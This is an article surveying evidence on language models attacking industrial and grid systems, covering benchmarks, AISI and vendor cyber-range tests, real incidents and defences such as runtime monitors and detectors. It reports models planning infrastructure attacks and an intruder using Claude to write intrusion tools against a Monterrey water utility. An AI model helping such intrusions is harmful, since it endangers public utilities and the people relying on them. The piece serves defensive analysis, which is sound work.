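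GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, so a current one would probably do better on requirements where reasoning helps. On the Chasing Cars requirement where LLM-Falsifier beat FReaK by a wide margin, GPT-5 mini succeeded in all ten runs, GPT-5 nano in one, and the open model gpt-oss-20b in none. But gpt-oss-20b beat GPT-5 mini on CC5 and found the only violation by any of the three models on the second gear requirement. It is unclear whether a stronger model would cope better with plateaus and trained networks, because the obstacle there may be missing information rather than weak reasoning.

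### Ranking weak points in a simulated grid

A tester may want to know which chain of failures, starting in a power grid's communication network, would do the most physical harm. Engineers can find it by simulating the failure of each component and following the effects through the grid, but this takes time. In *LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids*, Elshazly, Roberts and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could approximate the answer from a description of the layout and standard public catalogues of threats.

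One team tested three open models, small enough to run on modest hardware, on the 14-bus benchmark network with a layer of simulated routers. Each model ranked the most critical points and proposed routes from the routers to the physical grid. The team compared the rankings with simulations of cascading failures, in which one failure causes others, without showing the models the simulation results. It averaged the scores over 1,000 runs.

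Without the threat information, about one of a model's top three routers was also in the simulation's top three. With it, two or three were, depending on the model. For the physical network, the best models' top seven points agreed with the simulation's top seven about 85% of the time, but a random choice of seven from the 14 points would agree on half of them on average.

Full routes were harder, and at best 48% of the proposed routes exactly matched a reference route in both points and order. That figure doesn't show how many would have worked, because the reference came from another program that combined threat scores with the simulated harm, and nobody tried out the routes. Some of the agreement may also arise because the reference drew on the same kind of threat report that the models used.

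Elshazly and colleagues also report that the language models took 75% to 85% less time than that program, 40 to 90 seconds per route compared with about 350. The program spent around 180 of those 350 seconds simulating cascading failures. An operator could run that simulation once for a given layout and reuse the result, which would cut the program's time to about 170 seconds per route. The team hasn't tested larger grids, where the simulations would take longer but the description given to the model would also grow.

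A grid operator already has the network's layout and can simulate failures, so a quick, rough ranking helps most when the network has just changed and the operator has to decide what to simulate first.

### Working with a digital substation

A substation is where a grid switches lines and changes voltage. In a digital substation, networked devices do the measuring and protecting. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tests whether language models can work with such devices. Of its 81 tasks, 30 required the model to interpret configuration files and another 30 required it to interpret recordings of network traffic. The other 21 required it to interact with emulated devices, and a program that the model could not access checked whether the device's state had actually changed.

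GPT-5.1, the best of five models, succeeded in 86.4% of attempts over three runs. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download, succeeded in 76.6%, and GPT-5 nano in 43.3%. The models were nearly perfect at taking inventory from files but weaker when they had to combine several sources or keep track of a live device.

In a separate comparison, the team gave the models ready-made functions for industrial communication instead of leaving them to compose every command. Average success rose from 58.1% to 77.8%. On the live tasks, GPT-5.1 went from 60.1% to 98.1% and Qwen3.5 from 25.5% to 82.4%, while GPT-5.1's results on files barely changed. Keppler and colleagues conclude that the models cannot yet do reliable multi-step work on live systems. Their figures suggest that the strongest model, at least, struggled mostly with operating the interface. Unfamiliar industrial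 technology is therefore not a reliable barrier to such models, because one expert can build the functions and many people can then use them.

CritBench emulates the devices in software but not the grid they would be connected to. A model that changes a protective setting passes the task, even though a second protection might have prevented harm in a real substation. In the terms used earlier, the benchmark measures failures of single components. It also provides little evidence about models newer than GPT-5.1, which had several successors by the end of 2026.

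### Plans that work on paper

Frenos, a company that sells security products for industrial systems, tested ten models, which it didn't name, on planning attacks against simulated water and power systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. This is the most widely reported figure in this area.

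The study comprised 16,980 tests, made up of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulator runs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, an Italian account of the study, lists the individual scores.

| Group | Complete plans that succeeded |
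|---|---|
| Three best commercial models | 92.9%, 91.9%, 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8%, 17.9% |
| Best open-weight model from outside the United States | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The researchers gave the models information about the target, the attacker's existing access, the possible actions and the goal, so the models only had to put the actions in order. A simulation then tested whether the plan would reach the goal. Frenos itself noted that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and that the study doesn't show a model choosing a target or carrying out an attack without human direction.

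Small differences in accuracy on each decision can produce a gap as large as the one between the groups. Suppose a plan needs ten correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each one right 99% of the time completes about 90% of plans, while a model that is right 90% of the time completes about 35%. If the real plans have a similar structure, the models near 35% may need only a modest improvement to reach the top group, so defenders shouldn't count on their scores staying low. Frenos also used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and its chief technology officer told Sabin that a better one could have raised the scores.

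Outsiders can't repeat the study without the names of the models, and they can't tell whether the low scores reflect poor planning or refusals to help. Frenos also has a commercial interest in alarming results. The 90% figure is best read as the chance that a strong model can order known steps correctly in a simulation. A company that wants to test its own defences could use a model in the same way.

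### Government tests on an industrial range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to sell, tests advanced models on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks that an agent (a model that can run tools and commands by itself) has to work through step by step. One range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system and has seven steps.

At first, models made little progress on a seven-step attack scenario. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent of these completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and no run got past the third.

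In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts but couldn't finish the Cooling Tower range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it got stuck on the range's ordinary office-technology sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a few weeks later, a newer version of the model became the first to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

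These ranges are easier to attack than a defended plant because the agent starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for it, and it isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. As in the four-state example earlier, even a small chance of detection at each failed attempt would lower the agent's chance of success. Monitoring would lower it more for an agent that succeeds by trying many things than for one that succeeds right away.

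AISI has since made its office-network test harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the range had automated protection but no human responders. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than intended.

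The network had no industrial part, so the result is not evidence about plants. It is relevant because Mythos Preview had got stuck in the office sections in April. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the tests don't show a model evading a capable security team.

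Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, ran tests that were closer to real machinery. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory network built like a factory, with real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models met all eight objectives, and in the last one they moved the arm. In one run, a model breached the outer boundary and was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes later. Its operators had told it which parts of the network to work on but gave it no engineering documents.

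Humans had to approve anything with a physical effect, so the tests don't show what the models would have done alone. Security measures slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. Moving an arm on command was also not a system-level failure, since the factory had no production process to disrupt. Like Frenos, the company that ran the tests benefits from the concern the tests cause.

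### Physical insight, speed or lower skill

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that damaging an industrial process is harder than getting into its network, because an intruder who can send commands may not know which ones would matter to the process. If language models supplied that engineering knowledge, they would remove a barrier that protects even plants with poorly secured networks.

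There is little evidence for this so far. LLM-Falsifier exploited everyday physics, such as the effect of a throttle, and failed where the behaviour depended on a trained network. The attack-path study tested whether models could guess which points matter in a tiny grid. Neither of these studies nor CritBench tested whether a model could produce false readings that satisfy a grid's equations, or push a process towards an unsafe state while a detector was running. Numerical methods have done both in simulation, as earlier sections described. A language model could instead write and run the numerical program itself, but none of the three studies tested this.

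There is better evidence that models speed up attacks. In the Booz Allen tests, the models mostly used familiar methods that a skilled engineer could have used, but one run combined work that would have taken several specialists days. The next section covers an intrusion with the same pattern. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the security firm Dragos found no new industrial technique in that intrusion, but much faster use of known ones. Faster attacks leave operators less time to notice and respond, which weakens any defence that relies on a person reading an alarm.

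Whether attackers need less skill depends on the task. Booz Allen's operators gave little technical guidance, and the models still succeeded with known methods. Researchers at Forescout, another security company, set a more original task, adapting a known attack program from one industrial controller to another. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that the attempt succeeded, but only with significant input from the researchers and more than $500 in fees for the last stage alone. Trying to take the attack further ruined the controller. A novice would have had trouble supplying that input, and at a working plant the failure would probably have alerted the staff.

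Testers also benefit from needing less skill. In the 2025 contest, ATheNA failed to break the speed limit even with an engineer's hint about the pedals. LLM-Falsifier inferred the same idea from the pedals' names and broke the limit on its first attempt. An engineer who can label signals and state a requirement no longer needs to know how to guide a search. The labels would also help an outsider's search, so documents that explain the signals are worth protecting along with the readings themselves.

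## What have real attacks on infrastructure and vehicles used?

In most attacks that have disrupted real infrastructure, intruders used ordinary access to equipment that accepted their commands, then switched it off, erased it or locked its operators out. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously fooling a learned component in a grid or vehicle. Since late 2025, however, intruders have used language models to speed up their work.

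### Kyiv, December 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a year after an earlier attack on Ukraine's grid, intruders opened every circuit breaker in a transmission substation outside Kyiv. The outage lasted just over an hour and, according to the grid operator, Ukrenergo, cut about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption at that time of night.

The outage may not have been the intruders' main aim. The security firm Dragos found from the logs that they had disabled the station's computers about an hour after opening the breakers, so staff could no longer monitor it. They then tried to disable four protective relays, but sent the commands to the wrong place. Dragos concluded that the intruders expected staff to switch the station back on without this protection, which could have injured engineers and caused damage lasting weeks or months. Staff may also have restored power sooner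 than the intruders expected.

As in the attack policies described earlier, each step of the plan changed the conditions for the next, but these findings include no evidence that software derived the plan. The case is also relevant to the grid studies, because relays protect equipment from a false forecast only if the attacker can't also access the relays.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, coordinated attacks hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large heat and power plant. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's computer-security incident response team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

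The intruders damaged control equipment where the farms connect to the grid. The grid operator lost contact with the farms and couldn't control them remotely, but they kept generating electricity. The large plant heats almost half a million customers. The intruders had long had access to its network, but security software blocked their data-erasing program and the heat stayed on. They had automated part of the attack on the farms, but the automation carried out a plan they had prepared after studying the sites.

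CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) made another target public more than seven months later. Intruders had shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment at a smaller plant that heats 50,000 residents. Staff responded quickly, so the outage was short and nobody lost heating. The investigation took more than three months. The intruders entered the plant by a route that, to CERT Polska's knowledge, had never been seen in a real attack. It depended partly on a configuration mistake that surveys found to be common in Poland.

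Investigators disagree about who did it. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack overlapped heavily with those of a group known as Berserk Bear, which had no publicly known destructive attacks until then. The security company ESET examined the malicious software and attributed the attack, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, another group linked to Russia. In early 2026, before the stopped turbine was public, ESET also said it knew of no successful disruption, according to Security Affairs (2026).

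### A water utility near Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. The security firm Gambit recovered material from the campaign and asked Dragos to examine one victim, a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

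The intruder used two commercial services. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and revised the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and produced structured text in Spanish. The intruder had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment and no meaningful knowledge of it. Within hours of the intruder gaining access, Claude surveyed the utility's office network, identified a system that linked that network to the operational technology, and rated the system a valuable target. Dragos says people working by hand usually take considerably longer to do this.

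Claude then researched the system and made many automated login attempts, all of which failed. The attack had moved very quickly until then, but an ordinary login stopped it. Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had entered the operational technology. It also found no new industrial technique, and writes that it has not observed autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure in real attacks.

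In a statement quoted by WaterWorld, the head of the security firm Red Sift said that such tools lower the barrier to entry "almost to zero". The case supports this for the office network, where the intruder succeeded, but not for the industrial network. Dragos concludes that prevention alone will become less effective and that utilities should also monitor their industrial networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, but the speed of the intrusion makes the advice worth taking seriously.

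### American warnings in 2026

Several American warnings in 2026 concern industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and motors. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by seven agencies published in April and updated on 22 July, describes intruders who changed the controllers' programs and the data on operators' displays. They also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone being alerted.

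According to the advisory, this activity caused operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases. CISA's press release (2026) leaves out "a few", which makes the harm sound more widespread.

Days after the update, intruders began locking water utilities out of their controllers. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents in at least seven states, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The harm depended partly on whether a controller only monitored equipment or also ran it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

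Published counts of these attacks measure different things. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* counts the exposed systems that intruders targeted, not those they disrupted. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) describes an attack on more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota that forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours.

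On 19 August, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the federal energy and environment departments warned in a joint advisory that unnamed actors were using AI-generated scripts against controllers in American energy, water, chemical, food and manufacturing sites (NSA, 2026). The advisory describes reconnaissance and tool testing, probably in preparation for later disruption, but reports no physical damage.

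The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working tools. They don't give measurements, but the claim fits the Monterrey case and the laboratory tests in the previous section. Experts interviewed for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) agreed that AI saves time and expertise but doesn't fundamentally change how intruders break in. One of them, Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks, said attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it.

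Brian Proctor heads Frenos, the company behind the planning tests described earlier. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), he went further, saying that the reconnaissance is the first half of a disruptive operation and that the second half takes little effort once the first is done. The Kyiv attack is evidence against this, because the intruders controlled the substation and still failed at the step that could have caused lasting damage.

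### Who was behind the American cases

The seven-agency advisory attributes the campaign it describes to Iranian-affiliated actors. Neither the FBI's alert about the water utilities nor the August advisory names an attacker. Press accounts often merge the three. For instance, Tom's Hardware (2026) opens its article on the August advisory by saying that the agencies blamed Iranian hackers, but later says that the agencies did not specify where the attacks came from.

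Some evidence suggests a connection. Two groups linked to Iran claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack, according to Mondaq, and the seven-agency advisory covers some of the same types of equipment as the August one. But the FBI had seen the July lockouts on only one manufacturer's controllers, and the August advisory concerns another's. The claims of responsibility may also be false, since intruders may want credit for attacks they didn't carry out.

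Sabin relays a report in the *Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the country's wider supply. Mueller had medium confidence that the same actor was responsible for this attack and the American ones. The type of plant and the devices involved were not public when Sabin wrote.

### What the cases share

Most of these intrusions exploited weak access control on systems that outsiders could reach. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that CISA and the US Department of Energy, in reviewing the Polish attacks, stressed that the intruders had used default passwords. In the American cases, the controllers were often connected directly to the internet. Their owners may not have known, because outside contractors with remote access had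 sometimes set up the connection.

The physical effects were mostly local and brief. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in November 2026 that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized and caused minimal damage to poorly protected" industrial sites, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). He also warned that the consequences could be devastating if systems stayed vulnerable.

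### How this compares with the research

| | Attacks in the research | Observed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Sensor readings, images or forecast inputs | Switches, programs, passwords and displays |
| What the attacker needs | Knowledge of a model, or many trials on a copy | A way in, and some idea of what the equipment does |
| How the attacker deals with alarms | Keeps the false data within what the check accepts | Often ignores them; in one campaign, disabled them |
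| Usual result | A wrong output, or an accident in a simulator | Lost remote control, manual operation or a short outage |

The seven-agency advisory describes the closest parallel to the hidden attacks on plants covered earlier. Staff saw false data on their displays while the process could move into an unsafe state, which is also what the hidden attacks aim for. The researchers' attackers have to imitate the plant well enough to pass a check, but these intruders turned off the alarm functions, so making the check harder to fool wouldn't have helped. A separate alarm that the intruders couldn't reach might have helped.

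NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that hackers attacked supermarkets in Europe by remotely pushing hundreds of refrigerators to temperatures as high as 49°C. In a study of sensor attacks, the attacker would make a thermometer read too cold and wait for the controller to respond. Intruders who can command the refrigerators directly don't need that step, so they may not bother with false data.

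The research matters more where an attacker can influence only a system's inputs, such as a weather feed or a road sign. It could also matter more if operators close off their exposed controllers, because altering data might then be the easiest attack left. This is a guess, and no case so far shows such a shift.

There is even less to compare for vehicles. The attacks on commercial cars described earlier were researchers' demonstrations. NDTV also mentions reported network breaches on two tankers crossing the Atlantic, but doesn't describe any effect on their steering or engines. A network breach isn't evidence that anybody controlled the ship, let alone fooled a learned component.

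### Would anybody know?

Most attacks that become public are ones that staff can't miss. A locked-out operator or a stopped turbine prompts an investigation, but a slightly wrong forecast usually doesn't. Suppose a load forecaster's daily errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%, and an attacker makes one day's forecast 3% too low. Forecasts would be at least that far below the actual load about two days a month without any attack, so the operator would have no particular reason to suspect one.

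Investigators took over three months to explain what happened to the Polish turbine, even though they knew something had gone wrong and could eventually identify the device the intruder had used. An attack that fools a model might involve no intruder on the network. Investigators would need the exact inputs the model received, and an independent record of the true values to check whether someone had altered those inputs. For a car crash, they would need saved images from the seconds before it and would have to rule out glare, dirt and an ordinary mistake by the detector.

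A lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, although there may well have been none. If one attack in ten relied on fooling a learned component, and investigators recognised one in five of those, the chance that they would recognise none in 20 investigated attacks is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

People can also suspect an attack where there was none. In November 2026, failures hit American banks, government networks and air travel while officials were warning about Iranian hackers. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that the director of national intelligence attributed the failures to maintenance and technical changes. A learned component that fails during a period of tension could raise the same suspicion, and without a record of its inputs, an operator might be unable to confirm or rule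 out an attack.

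## Which defences work against attacks found by automated search?

Better access control would have prevented most of the intrusions in the previous section. Attacks that work through a system's inputs need other defences, such as protecting a basic set of meters or hardening the weakest component, both described earlier. Defences that limit what a system may do, whatever its inputs, offer the strongest guarantees, but the proofs behind them cover small systems and usually assume that readings have not been falsified. Defences that train a model to resist attacks are easier to apply to large models, but they can fail against attacks unlike those used in training.

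### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training shows a model altered inputs together with the correct answers. At each step, the software searches for the permitted change *r* that makes the model's error largest, and then adjusts the model's weights *w* to reduce that error. The aim is to choose *w* so as to minimise the average, over the training examples, of

max over *r* of loss(*f*(*x* + *r*), *y*)

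where *f* is the model, *x* the honest input and *y* the correct answer.

In the toy stop-sign detector from an earlier section, changing all 100,000 pixels by one brightness step could lower the score by 100. Adversarial training would favour a detector that relies on fewer pixels, say 1,000 of them with weights of 0.01 instead of 0.001. The same change then lowers the score by only 10, so a sign with a score of 30 is still detected. But the detector no longer uses the other 99,000 pixels, which also carried some information, so it may do worse on ordinary pictures.

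An, Stankovic and Ma (2026), in *LOGIC-DIFF*, tested a standard form of adversarial training on a model that forecasts traffic and air quality in Los Angeles six hours ahead. The training cut the forecasting error under a strong gradient attack by about 30%, but raised the error on untampered data by about 12%. Models trained against sensor outages and tested on replayed readings did 6% to 8% worse than a model with no defence, as did models trained against replayed readings and tested on outages. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect could therefore use adversarial training and end up less safe.

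### Retraining on counterexamples

Falsification can supply training examples for a whole controller. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) used it to train a controller for a simulated ship that must reach a goal while obeying the international rules for avoiding collisions. The study covers three types of encounter with one other ship, all requiring the controlled ship to give way.

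During training, a search steers another ship to make the ship with the learned controller break a rule. The other ship must obey the rules itself, so any violation is the learned controller's fault. The search first creates an encounter, because a ship that meets nobody satisfies "if you meet another ship, give way" without doing anything, and then looks for a violation. Each round adds 16 new scenarios to the pool of 1,024 that the controller trains on, replacing the oldest ones.

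The team compared three search methods with a baseline controller that trained on random scenarios, and repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

| Measure | Baseline | Trained on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios: obeys the rules when they apply | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Random scenarios: obeys the rules, counting cases where none applies | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Random scenarios: reaches the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
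| Adversarial scenarios: obeys the rules when they apply | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

Compliance doubled on the adversarial scenarios, and the choice of search method made little difference. The gain on random traffic is smaller than it appears in the first row. A rule applied in 33% to 38% of random scenarios for the retrained ships, compared with 21% for the baseline, so the retrained ships had more chances to break one. Across all random scenarios, violations fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%, a difference smaller than the spread between seeds.

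Retraining also made the ships far less likely to reach their goal. Part of that loss may come from how Müller and colleagues tuned the training settings, which they did on the baseline and then reused for the other controllers. But large evasive manoeuvres also take a ship away from its goal, and a controller that rarely gets the ship there isn't much use, however well it behaves otherwise.

The adversarial test scenarios came from pools that the searches had filled during training. The study therefore shows that the controllers learned from such cases, but not how easily a new search would find violations in the finished controllers. A tester would need to run that search before trusting the improvement.

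### Proving that a controller stays safe

Verification tries to prove that no permitted input can lead to an unsafe state, whereas falsification searches for such an input and can't prove that none exists. One way to prove this is to find a set of safe states that the system can never leave once inside.

Suppose a plant is safe while its deviation *x* from its target is between −1 and 1. Without control, *x* grows by 10% at each step. A neural network chooses the control action, and a verification program has proved that its output always stays within 0.05 of −0.6*x*. Random disturbances change *x* by at most 0.1 per step. The next deviation is then 1.1*x* − 0.6*x*, or 0.5*x*, give or take 0.15. If *x* starts in the safe range, the next deviation is at most 0.65 in size, so the system stays safe at every step.

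The proof holds for every sequence of disturbances within the limit, including the worst one an attacker could choose. It can also cover false readings. If an attacker shifts the reading by *s*, the action changes by 0.6*s*, and the system stays safe as long as 0.65 + 0.6*s* is at most 1. Shifts of up to 0.58 therefore can't push this plant out of its safe range, provided the network's error bound also holds for the shifted readings. The proof doesn't cover larger shifts.

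Network size is the main obstacle to verification. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and a program that checked every combination for 20 units would face about a million cases. For 256 units, the number of cases has 78 digits. Verification tools calculate bounds instead, but loose bounds widen quickly from step to step. For example, if *x* starts between 0.9 and 1.0, and the network's small error and the disturbances are ignored, a crude program works out the ranges of 1.1*x* and −0.6*x* separately and adds them, which gives 0.39 to 0.56. The true range is 0.45 to 0.50. After ten steps the crude range is about 20 wide, although the true range has shrunk almost to a point. Better tools keep track of how the two terms depend on each other, but need more computation.

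Proofs about whole closed loops generally concern controllers with a handful of inputs rather than camera pictures. Pictures are also hard to write requirements for, because nobody has a formula for which pixel patterns show a stop sign. Even without cameras, writing the requirement to be proved can be the hard part. Müller and colleagues point out that the sea rules for two ships can contradict one another when a third ship arrives, and that it is difficult to prove a set of rules can always be obeyed, even with simplified ship movements.

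### A simple controller that takes over

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks each action that the learned controller proposes. If the action could lead to a state from which a simple fallback controller could no longer keep the system safe, the fallback takes over. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the fallback, which are simpler than the learned controller.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, its fallback controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks twice a second. The learned controller might accelerate by up to 2 metres per second squared until the next check. In that half-second the car would cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second, and it would then need another 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore hand over to the fallback once the gap falls below about 54.4 metres, regardless of how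 good the learned controller is.

The guarantee depends on the distance reading. If an attacker makes every distance look 20% longer, a true gap of 50 metres reads as 60, and the monitor lets the car continue. In the worst case, the car has 39.75 metres left at the next check and hits the obstacle at about 6.6 metres per second despite full braking. The designer can allow for this error by requiring a reading of at least 65.2 metres, but the car must then keep a longer gap on every trip. A separate sensor that the attacker can't reach would protect the car while using less road space.

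Müller and colleagues recommend a safeguard of this kind for anyone who wants a guarantee, since retraining offers none. An existing safeguard for ships chooses from a fixed list of actions. They leave for future work both extending it to continuous steering and developing a capable fallback that is proven safe. They also warn against overly cautious designs. The driving agent Interfuser, for example, ran out of time because it was too cautious.

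### Checking readings against physics over time

The residual test looks at one set of readings at a time, so it can't notice an error that is small but lasting. Albustami, Taha and Bou-Harb (2025), in *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids*, compare it with a running total. At each step, the running total adds the squared residual *z* and subtracts a fixed allowance *b*:

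*c*ₖ = max(0, *c*ₖ₋₁ + *z*ₖ − *b*)

The alarm sounds when the running total *c* passes a limit. With two independent readings and no attack, noise gives *z* an average of 2. If the allowance *b* is 3, *c* keeps falling back to zero. A small attack that raises the average of *z* to 4 adds about 1 to *c* per step. With a limit of 50, the alarm then sounds after roughly 50 steps, or under two seconds at 30 readings a second. An attacker who knows the allowance can still keep the average just below it, so the test limits a lasting attack but doesn't rule it out.

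Many studies of attacks on power grids model only the steady flow of power. In a fuller model, the speeds and angles of the generators must also agree with the flows at every moment, so an attacker has to satisfy both sets of equations and avoid detection. In the same paper, Albustami and colleagues report from simulations on a 39-bus network that this coupling significantly restricts how far a hidden attack can move the estimate. Studies that use the simpler model may therefore overestimate what an attacker can do.

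Some operators lack an accurate, current model of their own grid. In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead use recent readings to infer the rules that readings should follow. Their method finds the directions in which genuine readings hardly ever move, and raises an alarm when readings start to move that way. How the readings are scaled matters a great deal. In the triangle of towns from an earlier section, the flow readings 4, 3 and 7 satisfy the rule that the first two add up to the third. Data scientists often rescale each meter's readings by that meter's typical variation, which breaks the rule. Dividing all three readings by the same number, here 8.6, gives 0.465, 0.349 and 0.814, which still satisfy it.

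In simulations on networks of 14 to 118 buses, Li and colleagues report that the method caught small attacks that several learned detectors missed. However, an alteration that exactly satisfies the grid's equations adds nothing to the residual in the directions that physics forbids. The method can presumably detect such an alteration only if it changes the readings in a way that was rare in the recorded data, so an attacker who imitates common changes in demand should be much harder to catch.

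### Rules inside the model

An and colleagues' defence, LogiC-Diff, builds temporal-logic rules into a forecaster. The rules require, for example, that a quantity stay within a band, that two quantities rise together, or that a rise at one sensor follow a rise at another. Software learns the rules' limits from clean data.

Suppose a sensor should always read between 20 and 60, and an outage turns four hourly readings of about 36 into 35, 0, 0 and 38. The nearest sequence that obeys the rule is 35, 20, 20 and 38, but the two 20s are still wrong. LogiC-Diff passes this sequence to a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to remove noise from data. The model generates a plausible repair, perhaps with 36 for the missing hours, and LogiC-Diff blends the two sequences in learned proportions. The forecaster uses the blended readings, and a second stage corrects its forecast in the same way.

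The table gives the average squared error of the traffic and air-quality forecasts, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | No attack | Gradient attack | Sensor outage | Replayed readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.154 | 0.325 | 0.469 | 0.538 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.172 | 0.226 | 0.484 | 0.459 |
| LogiC-Diff | 0.155 | 0.197 | 0.246 | 0.207 |

LogiC-Diff lost almost no accuracy on unattacked data, and it helped most against outages and replays, which disturb the order of events. On a second dataset, from small drones, it had the lowest error in six of eight attack settings. Adversarial training did slightly better in the other two, but the difference was within the uncertainty.

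It is less clear that the rules have to be built into the model. According to the paper's text, forcing the forecasts to obey the rules barely helped against gradient attacks, with errors of about 0.32, but the results table gives 0.225 for the same method, about as good as adversarial training. The table also lists a version of LogiC-Diff that forces the final forecast to obey every rule, and its error (about 0.173) is lower than the full method's. If the table is right, an operator could get a good part of the benefit from a simple filter on the output.

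Loose or missing rules did little harm, but the paper concludes that misleading rules are worse than none. A rule learned from quiet months could therefore make the model "correct" data from a genuine emergency to look like a normal day. The experiments also measure only forecasting error, and a large error doesn't always cause a harmful decision, as the factory study showed.

### Hiding a signature in the control signal

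The watermark described earlier, a random signature hidden in the control actions, can expose a replay attacker, but a weak watermark takes time to do so.

Suppose a controller cancels each deviation as soon as it sees it, so that every reading is a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1. The defender adds +0.2 or −0.2 to each action, chosen at random and kept secret. In genuine readings, the product of the secret signal and the next reading averages 0.04. In an earlier recording, the average is zero because the readings responded to a different signal. The products have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the defender needs roughly 400 steps before the two averages lie four standard errors apart.

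Doubling the signal to 0.4 cuts this to 100 steps, but the extra movement it causes in the plant grows from 4% to 16% of the normal variance. This movement is constant, even if no attack ever comes. The watermark still fails if the attacker can read the control signal.

### Changing the system faster than anyone can learn it

Moving-target defence makes an attacker's knowledge go out of date. Chen and colleagues did this by altering the power lines. In *ROAM*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026) shuffle the labels on the grid's sensors and leave the grid itself unchanged. An attacker who tries to alter the reading from one place then alters the reading from another. The attacker's matched changes are no longer consistent with each other, so the residual test is more likely to catch them.

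The control centre has to match the shuffled sensor values back to their sensors. It can use a shared secret, which takes under 2 milliseconds, or predict what each sensor should read and match the arriving values to the predictions, which takes about 90 milliseconds. Recovering 60% of the sensors by the first method and 40% by the second takes about 18 milliseconds. A reinforcement-learning agent decides how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how to recover them. If the secret leaks, this affects only the sensors that depend on it.

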